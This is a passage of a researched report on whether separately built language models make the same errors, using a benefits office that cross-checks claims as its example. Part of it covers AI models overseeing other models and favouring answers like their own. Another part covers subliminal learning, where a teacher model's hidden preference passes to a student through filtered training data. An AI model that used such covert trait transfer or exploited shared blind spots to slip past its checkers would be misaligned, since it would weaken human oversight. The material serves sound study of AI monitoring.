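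Many designs avoid the problem by using the second system to detect faults and switching to a safe fallback when it finds one. In the Airbus A310, as Knight and Leveson describe it, two different programs on different processors control the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs stay too far apart, the system disconnects, and the crew can fly and land the aircraft with backup procedures. Swedish State Railways also ran two programs to control trains around Gothenburg, and a disagreement turned the signals red. Later Airbus flight controls use pairs of computers in which one monitors the other. If the two disagree, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of software, takes over. These are all forms of cross-checking, in the terms used for the benefits office.

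Cross-checking needs fewer fault-free versions than voting. Bishop calculates that if each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, a pair that stops whenever its members disagree has a 75% chance of being guaranteed safe, while a voting group of three has only a 50% chance of being guaranteed right. Bishop assumes the worst case, in which all faulty versions fail in the same way.

Nuclear engineers also try to avoid giving two systems the same job. In Canada's CANDU reactors, two different computer systems trigger two separate shutdown mechanisms, so they do not have to vote on a shared output. Since the 1990s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has told designers to assume that a common software fault has disabled the protection system during an accident, and to show that some other means would still keep the reactor safe. NUREG/CR-6303, a 1994 guidance report for the Commission,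 distinguishes six kinds of diversity: design, equipment, function, people, signals and software. Using separate teams, the basic requirement of N-version programming, mainly provides diversity of people.

Diversity of signals may be the most useful of the six for a benefits office. In a reactor, for example, one system responds to temperature and another to pressure. The office could have one system read the payslips in the claimant's file and another check income against the employer's tax returns. That would help when a scan is blurred or a payslip is unusual.

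Pairing systems of different complexity can help too. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) analyses a complicated system paired with one simple enough that it might contain no faults. For the office, the simple system could be a short program that compares a verified income with the legal limit. It could not read a doctor's letter, but an error in reading one would not affect the arithmetic.

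In *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) reviewed the ways engineers try to make versions differ and found that too little was known to support any strong general recommendation.

### Statutes as specifications

Much of this engineering practice relies on a safe state, such as a red signal that delays trains but hurts nobody. A benefits office has no equivalent. Refusing a disputed claim may leave someone without rent money, and granting it may leave them having to repay the money later. The closest option is to send the claim to a caseworker, which is safe only if the caseworker reviews the file soon.

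The office also has a less precise specification than the missile programmers had. Its systems must apply a benefits statute, and legislators leave many statutory terms open. Suppose the law requires couples to claim jointly and defines a couple as two people living together as partners. A claimant shares meals and some bills with a lodger, and the two were once in a relationship. Even if the file contains every relevant fact, the definition may not settle whether they must claim jointly.

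Experience with software suggests that gaps of this kind cause shared errors that are hard to remove. Bishop found that specifications were the main source of common faults in most of the early experiments, although Knight and Leveson ruled out their own specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. Testing tended to catch ordinary programming mistakes but miss misreadings of the specification. In one German experiment on reactor software, the specification accounted for 12 of the 104 initial faults and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

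Nogueira and colleagues regard their contest problems as a best case, because the instructions are clear and each problem has one correct behaviour. They infer that systems are unlikely to fail independently on messier work. That is plausible, but an unclear rule can also lead systems to give different answers. In a project on reactor protection software, teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote three programs, and Bishop reports that all the faults found when the programs were compared came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults appeared in one program only, and two appeared in two programs. Comparing all three programs could expose all seven faults. A majority vote would have corrected the five but missed the other two, because two of the three programs shared each fault. An office applying unclear rules therefore has good reason to examine disagreements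 instead of settling them by vote.

Comparing the systems' outputs cannot reveal a mistake in the instructions they share. If the office's guidance misstates the law and every vendor builds its system to follow that guidance, the systems will all agree on the wrong answer. Bishop warns that heavy reliance on diverse software can produce "high conformity to the wrong specification". Claimants' appeals to a tribunal would be a better safeguard against this than another vendor, because a tribunal applies the statute rather than the guidance.

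On some claims there is no error to find, because the law has no settled answer. Two careful officials with the whole file could disagree about whether a claimant and a lodger are a couple. If three systems vote two to one that they are, the result is one interpretation of the statute, and it could change after a vendor updates its model. The way the office counts votes can also decide the outcome. Suppose one system marks a claimant as failing only the income condition, a second marks the claimant as failing only the residence condition, and a third marks both conditions as met. Counting the systems' recommendations gives two to one for refusal, but counting their votes on each condition gives two to one that the claimant meets it.

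Software projects dealt with unclear specifications by having a coordinator answer the teams' questions and send every correction to all of them. In one NASA experiment each team asked about 150 questions on average, while in a later project with a better specification the average was 11. A benefits office could similarly collect the claims on which its systems disagree, ask its lawyers to settle the disputed point, and give every vendor the same ruling. The systems would then treat similar claimants alike, but they would all depend on that ruling, so if the lawyers got it wrong, comparing the systems would not reveal the error, however diverse the vendors were.

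## How similar the errors of current models are

The earlier examples assumed that the errors of the benefits office's systems had a correlation of 0.5. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much the errors of real language models overlap. Most used benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. None used benefits claims, so their results are only a rough guide for the office.

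### Giving the same wrong answer

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public ranking of models run at Stanford. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On a ranking run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance.

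Some pairs were much closer than that. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An office that bought from both companies would, for most purposes, have had only one system.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for accuracy and other characteristics. Accuracy made a bigger difference. On Helm, the expected agreement rose by more than 13 points when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Two of the better models from rival companies would therefore agree on more of their mistakes than two average models from one company.

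Kim and colleagues also ran a test closer to office work, in which twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the gaps between the models' ratings and the human ones had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation may come from the human ratings, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge are subjective. If the person rated a good applicant too low, every accurate model would appear to rate that applicant too high.

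The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. It doesn't show how often both are wrong, which could be on 1% of questions or on 20%. The office needs to know that rate because a claim can only succeed or fail, so two systems that are both wrong about a claim always give the same wrong answer.

### Chance-adjusted similarity

Counting how often two models agree doesn't answer that question either, because accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two independent systems that are each 95% accurate would agree on 90.5% of claims. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure they call CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

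CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree, assuming that they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on questions with four options. If their errors were independent, both would be right 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, CAPA is (80 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3), or about 0.42. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative score means that they agree less often.

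CAPA can also use the probability that each model gives to each option. For every question, Goel and colleagues multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the results. Two models that give granting a claim 51% and 49% therefore score almost the same as two that both give it 50%, even though the first two make different final recommendations. If an office has only its two systems' final recommendations to grant or refuse, and the systems have the same error rate, CAPA equals the error correlation ρ used in the earlier examples.

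Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, none newer than early 2025. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks they used. This is unwelcome for a government, which would normally choose vendors from the most accurate group.

Similarity also affects how well one model can check another. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine models judged whether written answers from 39 models were right, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model by the same developer, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But the Llama model was more accurate when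 the models could choose from a list of options, getting 51% right compared with 41% for the small Qwen model.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem when they used one model's answers to mark the others. That model accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underrates better models, because it marks them down when they are right and it is wrong. If a weak system checked another's work, it would send caseworkers many files in which the other system had made no mistake.

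### Measurements of the leading vendors' models

Most of the models in these two studies are ones no government would buy for casework, but several smaller studies compare the main vendors' products directly.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which rose to 0.78 after Spiro removed events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, as reported in earlier research, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

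That probably overstates the similarity. Suppose several forecasters know nothing about a set of events, half of which happen, and each independently names a probability within about 10 points of 50%. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.96 even though they share no misconception, because nearly all of each forecaster's error comes from the outcome, which is the same for everyone. All three models also overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The events were at least partly predictable, since the site's human forecasters as a group did much better on them, though they could update their forecasts as news came in.

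Fortuna and Bertalanič studied models' estimates of quantities and measured the errors in powers of ten. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.59 if the answers came from different models and 0.91 if they came from the same one. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. But this shared bias explained only a small part of the similarity in their errors, and models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other models.

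For grant-or-refuse decisions, studies that mark each answer right or wrong are more useful. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) tested five chatbots from October 2025 on the same 500 everyday calculations, such as the balance of a savings account after 18 months. ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 got between 45% and 63% right. Correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.38 to 0.65.

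Herambourg and colleagues see this as useful diversity and suggest that a combination of chatbots could be more robust than any one of them. Yet five systems with correlations in this range are equivalent to between about 1.4 and 2 independent ones, so they could fairly be called mostly redundant as well as partly complementary. The marking was strict. DeepSeek's answer to one savings question counted as wrong although it was less than $2 out on a balance of almost $54,000, and about a third of all errors concerned rounding or precision. Most of the researchers work for Omni Calculator, whose calculators supplied the correct answers.

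Two studies cover frontier models of 2026. In one of them, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better answer in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. A majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, about as often as the best judge alone. On 300 pairs from a dataset of safety judgements, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, below the judges' average of 71%.

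Using models from different vendors made little difference to how correlated their errors were in these tests. On the first dataset, the average error correlation was 0.42 among frontier models from different vendors and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was only 0.07, but the small models were right just 66% of the time.

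In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and many smaller ones. The average correlation was 0.53 on competition mathematics, 0.27 on programming problems and 0.25 on multiple-choice science questions. The table shows what these correlations would mean for the office if each of its systems were wrong on 5,000 claims a year.

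| Study and task | Error correlation | Independent systems that three are worth | Claims that two systems both get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 3 | 250 |
| Chen, science, multiple choice | 0.25 | 2.0 | 1,440 |
| Chen, programming | 0.27 | 1.9 | 1,530 |
| Herambourg and colleagues, least similar pair | 0.38 | 1.7 | 2,060 |
| Chen, mathematics | 0.53 | 1.5 | 2,770 |
| Hossain and colleagues, choosing the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 | 2,910 |
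| Hossain and colleagues, safety judgements | 0.60 | 1.4 | 3,100 |
| Herambourg and colleagues, most similar pair | 0.65 | 1.3 | 3,340 |

The assumed correlation of 0.5 therefore looks reasonable, though the range is wide and the task seems to matter at least as much as the choice of vendor. The last column is approximate because the correlation between errors depends partly on the error rate. Chen estimates that the correlation of 0.53 in mathematics reflects a correlation of 0.78 between the hidden scores behind the answers. At the office's lower error rate, the same hidden correlation would give an error correlation of about 0.44, and about 2,300 shared errors instead of 2,770.

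### Questions that every model gets wrong

Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every available system fails on the same case. In Chen's mathematics test, all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), about twice as many as the pairwise correlations implied. No method of choosing among the models' answers, including voting, could have solved those 17 problems.

Some of the 17 may be marking errors. A program compared each answer with the official one, and such programs can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. The best model scored only 84%, which is low for school-competition problems in mid-2026. An earlier version of the program understated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points before Chen corrected it.

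The question format also changed the result. In multiple-choice form, at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. Chen then removed the options and had a panel of five AI judges mark the written answers. Every model was wrong on 10 of the 79 questions in this second test, though at least one model had answered each of those 10 correctly in multiple-choice form. When dozens of models choose from a list, one will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck, but this is of little use to an office that doesn't know which model is right.

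A recommendation to grant or refuse a claim has only two possible answers, so luck plays a large part there too. Suppose two systems misread the same payslip. One overestimates the claimant's income and refuses the claim, while the other underestimates it and correctly grants the claim. An office that compares only their recommendations will count this as a useful disagreement. If it also recorded the income each system read from the payslip, it would see that both failed at the same step.

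### Similar answers to open questions

Officials also use models for work that has no single right answer, such as listing policy options or drafting letters. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than 70 models and reported in detail on 25. They gave each model 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

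Jiang and colleagues report that answers from different models to the same request had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, whereas random pairs of answers to different requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a description of phone cases. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared time to a river.

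That is a very low standard, because answers about phone cases naturally resemble each other more than they resemble answers about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Half of those pairs had similarities above about 0.7, so much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same request. Some of it remains unexplained, because the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. In a new test with 15 newer models, about 80% of the answers still compared time to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether models are unusually uniform, partly because nobody had collected human answers to the same requests.

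Wenger and Kenett (2026), in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, did compare models with people and found that models' answers resembled each other far more than people's answers did, even after they controlled for other differences. Similarity scores are also a crude measure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models on 279 open questions and found that they tended to give similar content in different words. When people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.40 with the kind of score that Jiang and colleagues used.

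Models that give similar answers to open-ended questions do not necessarily make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the open-ended answers of 38 models, including GPT-5.6, with their wrong answers on ten benchmarks. Similarity of meaning in the open-ended answers predicted almost nothing about shared errors. Roughly the fifth of model pairs closest in meaning shared about as many wrong answers as the pairs furthest apart.

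A measure based on file compression worked better. Tieman and Markou ran pairs of answers through a compression program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns of characters. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, overlap in wrong answers fell from 0.167 among the pairs with the most shared patterns to 0.086 among those with the fewest. An office could apply this test to vendors' sample letters without knowing any correct answers, but the relationship is too weak for it to replace a test on real claims.

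### How much overlap to expect

All these results depend on how much overlap between models is expected by chance. Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues estimate this as if every question were equally hard. But some questions are harder than others, and that alone could explain part of the overlap, as in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis of separately written programs.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data from Helm and Hugging Face using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The paper tested whether two models agreed more than their abilities and the questions' difficulties would predict. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less than predicted. Nikhil Garg is an author of both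 this paper and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own results. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will classify the questions in it as hard and show no excess correlation. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training. When analysed alone, these models showed almost no excess correlation, but it appeared once the researchers added other companies' models for comparison. The same thing happened with 40 closely related programs that predicted people's incomes.

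Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any overlap. In the extreme case, the baseline sets a separate chance of error for each system on each claim, and makes it 100% wherever the system was wrong, so the systems never overlap more than the baseline predicts. They conclude that the Helm data cannot show whether those models are a monoculture. The Hugging Face models, however, fell into two clusters that matched their developers and families better than their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

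Other studies have only partly accounted for question difficulty. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions and concluded that difficulty did not explain why similarity rises with capability. But that doesn't show how much of the similarity itself comes from difficulty. Tieman and Markou allowed for wrong options that many models choose, but they based the expected number of joint errors on each model's overall error rate, so hard questions can still inflate their results.

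Hossain and colleagues estimated question difficulty from the mistakes of the small models. After they adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation between frontier models on the first dataset was 0.467, compared with 0.465 before. This is weak evidence that the frontier models are alike in ways that difficulty cannot explain, because the adjustment could hardly have changed the result. The small models and the frontier models mostly failed on different questions, so the small models' mistakes are a poor guide to which questions are hard for frontier models.

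Cross-checking misses shared errors whatever their cause, but the cause matters when the office decides what to do about them. If a scan is too blurred for anyone to read, the office needs a better scan. If a caseworker can read it easily and only language models struggle, the office needs a different kind of check, which another language model may not provide. The office can't distinguish these cases through a statistical analysis of the models' answers, but it can by giving caseworkers a sample of the claims that all its systems got wrong.

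### Errors in the answer key

Mistakes in a benchmark's official answers also make models' errors look more similar than they are. If the official answer is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, and they all appear to make the same mistake. Suppose that 5% of the official answers in a test like the one by Hossain and colleagues were wrong, and that three judges made real mistakes on 3.3% of pairs, independently of each other. Each judge would score 92%, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.56, which are almost exactly the published figures.

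Nobody has shown that 5% of the answers in that dataset are wrong, so the example doesn't refute the finding. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong answers by reversing up to 10% of the answers in the key, which raised the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. However, they report this test for the small models, whose own mistakes far outnumber any errors in the key. Fortuna and Bertalanič, also using small models, flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong and found that removing those questions barely changed the models' shared error.

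This problem affects accurate models much more. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, but the errors in the answer key remain and cause a growing share of the answers marked wrong. Measured correlation would then rise with accuracy even if the models' real mistakes were independent. This may explain part of the trend that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found, though neither study shows how much.

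An office that tests its own systems will face the same difficulty. Suppose careful officials decide a random sample of 1,000 claims and get 1% wrong. If two systems are each wrong on 5% of claims, independently, both will contradict the officials on about 12 claims, and the officials will be wrong on about nine of those. The two systems would appear to have an error correlation of 0.14 when the true figure is 0.

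A second official can remedy this with little work by deciding those dozen claims again, without knowing what the systems recommended or what the first official decided. The sample size is a bigger limitation. With a true correlation of 0.5, each system would make about 50 mistakes in the sample and the two would share about 26, so the sample could only place the correlation between roughly 0.35 and 0.65.

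## Why separately developed models come to resemble each other

Different vendors' models make some of the same errors because some claims are hard for any reader. Much of the remaining overlap probably comes from how developers make their models, which differs surprisingly little between companies.

### The same web pages

Most developers begin with the same text. The nonprofit Common Crawl has saved more than 300 billion web pages and adds 3 to 5 billion a month. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes it as a foundation for training most language models. Developers remove duplicates and unwanted pages, such as adult sites, in different ways, but they keep much of the same material. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compared public collections of training text and found that two teams that had filtered Common Crawl independently had 9.19 billion Turkish tokens (words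 or parts of words) in common. An Arabic collection drawn from PDFs, by contrast, shared almost nothing with the other Arabic collections.

Outsiders can't measure the overlap between, say, Claude's training text and Gemini's, because the companies don't publish what they use. More is known about older models. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Google's PaLM among the models trained on parts of Common Crawl, and all three also used Wikipedia and collections of books. Developers license text from publishers too, which makes their training data more alike if a publisher sells to several of them and more distinctive if the licence is exclusive.

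Li and colleagues also tested whether shared data makes models alike by training pairs of small models and varying the share of training examples that the two had in common. The larger that share, the more similar the models' internal representations (the lists of numbers into which a model converts its input) tended to be. The language models in the test were tiny and trained on material such as Shakespeare or simple stories. Similar representations also need not produce the same errors. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on separate sets of images of the same kind were also alike. A vendor that used entirely different web pages might therefore still end up with a similar model if those pages describe the world in the same way.

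*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares how four developers' models misrepresent the world's writing systems and finds that all four err in the same direction on the same features. The paper attributes this to the web text all four were trained on. That is plausible, but a comparison of finished models cannot separate the effect of that text from the effect of later training.

### Training on other models' outputs

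Developers also train models on text that other models have written. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). In September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). American companies do it too. Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, according to TechRound. Grok and ChatGPT, two of the three models on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal, may therefore have more in common than one would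 expect of models from separate companies.

Outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign adds to a model's abilities, as Just Security points out, but they can compare models' behaviour. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, gave 18 models from 8 developers 150 customer-service tasks, such as cancelling a flight. They excluded steps that every successful model took, since the task required them, and compared the optional ones, such as an extra look-up of the customer's email address. Moonshot's Kimi-K2 matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 82.6% of these choices, slightly more than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 did. To check that distillation can have this effect, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on 200 transcripts of Claude at work. On a broader measure of tool use, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity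 to DeepSeek's R1, which was not used in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59.

However, shared habits don't prove shared failures. When both models in a pair completed a task, Kimi-K2 and Claude scored 0.66 for agreement on optional steps, compared with 0.20 for GPT-5 and Claude. When both failed, the scores were 0.36 and 0.26, and Kimi-K2 was slightly closer to GPT-5 than to Claude. The resemblance between Kimi-K2 and Claude was thus much weaker in failures, which are what the office needs to know about.

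Sharing a base model may make models more alike than sharing a teacher does. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, and a company can fine-tune an open-weight one instead of training its own. By February 2026, 69% of new models adapted from open ones used Alibaba's Qwen, up from 1% two years earlier, according to a report cited in Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Some prominent US developers build products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) notes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. In the Hugging Face data that Kim and colleagues analysed, models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often than others.

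*TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by the probabilities they give to the first token of an answer. It includes several small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, built on either Llama or Qwen. The Llama-based model resembled ordinary Llama models more than it resembled the other distilled models, so in this case the base model had a clearer effect on these probabilities than R1 did.

### Subliminal learning

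A student model can also acquire traits that its training text doesn't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "cat".

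If a bias passed between vendors' models in this way, nobody would find it by reading the training text. But the effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that only a little passes without a shared base, which Cloud and colleagues had thought necessary. They trained many students on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal, and others on numbers from a teacher without one. When the teacher and student were copies of the same small model, 97% of the students liked the animal more than any of the comparison students did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two models had been trained from different random starting values, with their training text in a different order, only 19% did, and the median increase was 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is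 Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that this is because the teacher's preference shifts its internal state in a direction partly specific to that model, so the resulting patterns in the numbers have less effect on a different one.

The effect is also fragile. One of Nief and colleagues' students mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when its instructions named ChatGPT, as they had during training. With empty instructions the figure was 13%, not far above the 9% before training. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a side effect of LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students on about 26,000 lists of numbers from a teacher that had a preference for cats. A student named the cat as its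 favourite animal 87% of the time with the smallest add-on and 3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. But ordinary fine-tuning could also pass on the preference with far more data.

Preferences pass between different models more easily through prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe experiments by Draganov and colleagues in which a teacher model that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions. Filters removed every answer that referred to the country, yet student models from other families still acquired the preference when trained on the rest. Later work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, and human readers could often identify them. Developers who distil rivals' models use prose and code, not lists of numbers, so prose seems the likelier way for one vendor's bias to reach another vendor's models.

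### Fine-tuning towards the same targets

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning makes models' answers uniform or exposes a uniformity that was already there. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared readers' and models' reviews of the same books. Readers' average opinions varied from very negative for some books to very positive for others, but a fine-tuned Llama 2 was positive about nearly every book. The researchers suspected that fine-tuning was the cause.

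Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the cause to what a model learns before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. The model did not pick up that comparison and instead compared time to a river in 48% of its answers. It learned the sandwich comparison only when the training set repeated it five to seven times. But when the added example used a comparison the model already tended to produce, a single copy made it appear in 48% to 92% of answers, depending on the topic. Fortier and colleagues studied sameness within a single model, but if several base models have learned the same tendencies from the web, similar fine-tuning would bring out those tendencies in all of them.

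Human feedback could add to the similarity. Spiro suggested it as one reason three vendors' models made similar forecasting errors, but did not test the idea. Rival developers have bought ratings from the same contractors, such as Scale AI, and raters who follow similar guidelines will probably reward similar answers. How much this contributes is unknown, and fine-tuning can also make models less similar. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found fewer signs of distillation in fine-tuned models than in base models.

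Developers also compete for high scores on the same benchmarks. Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that a shared goal makes models more alike even when the data are held constant. They trained pairs of models on identical pictures of coloured shapes and digits. In some pairs, one model learned to name the shape and the other the digit; in others, both learned to name the shape, digit and colour. The more the two tasks had in common, the more similar the models' representations became. Tuning models for the same mathematics and coding tests may have a similar effect, though this is a large extrapolation from small image classifiers.

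### Converging on the truth or on the same mistakes

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a more hopeful explanation, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve because the representations all approach the real structure of the world, much as accurate maps of one city resemble each other. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether different models place the same items close together. For example, two models agree if both put "payslip" near "wage statement" and far from "river".

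Results from later tests were more mixed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that model size itself inflates scores on such comparisons. They estimated how similar two models would look if the items were matched at random, and corrected the scores for this. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but models still agreed on which items were close neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that Gröger and colleagues' correction for models' many layers could itself have removed the overall convergence, so they regard the question as open.

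Other findings suggest that models share some structure. Jha and colleagues showed in 2025 that one model's embeddings, or representations of texts, can be translated into another's. Kim and colleagues think such similarities might help explain why models make the same errors. Distillation does not seem to be the whole cause. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) studied an internal pattern common to 14 small models, and two trained without distillation fitted it better than several distilled ones.

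Models can share a structure that is incorrect. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models converge on whatever produces their training data. For a language model, that is what people write. If most web pages about a benefit describe the rules from before a reform, every model that learns well from those pages will give the same outdated answer.

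Agreement on correct answers does the office no harm, and two systems can share fewer errors even as their errors become more correlated. If each system's error rate falls from 5% to 1% while the correlation doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the number of claims that both get wrong falls from about 1,680 to about 600 per 100,000. But the second system becomes less useful as a check, because it exposes only 40% of the first system's mistakes instead of about two-thirds.

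### How a government makes its systems more alike

A buyer can make two AI systems more alike. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things they may share: training data, the models they descend from, training methods, the surrounding tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard used in the check. Choosing a different vendor changes only the training methods and, in part, the models the systems descend from. The buyer controls several of the others.

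One of these is the retrieval database, a store of documents from which software picks relevant passages and passes them to the model along with the claim. The office would naturally build one database of rules and guidance for all its vendors. Suppose one paragraph in it still gives last year's income limit, so every system wrongly refuses the same 1,000 claims. If each system makes its other 4,000 errors independently, that paragraph alone produces a correlation of about 0.19 between any two systems' errors.

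Instructions can have a similar effect. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when it answered each question independently, but found a link when all the questions came with the same worked examples or used the same random seed. A misleading example in the office's standard instructions might cause the same error on many claims and in several systems. But rewording instructions made almost no difference to shared failures in the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues. Giving each vendor different worked examples, or letting each build its own database from the statute, seems more promising than changing the wording.

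Acceptance tests can remove useful differences too. If the office tests every system on the same 500 past claims, vendors will fix the errors that those claims reveal and may all leave the same other errors unfixed. Knight and Leveson gave each student's program its own set of tests for this reason. The problem is worse if some of those claims were decided wrongly, because a vendor can then get full marks only by repeating the wrong decisions. Purchasing conditions that require the same behaviour from every model may have good reasons behind them, such as treating claimants alike, but they can also remove a disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

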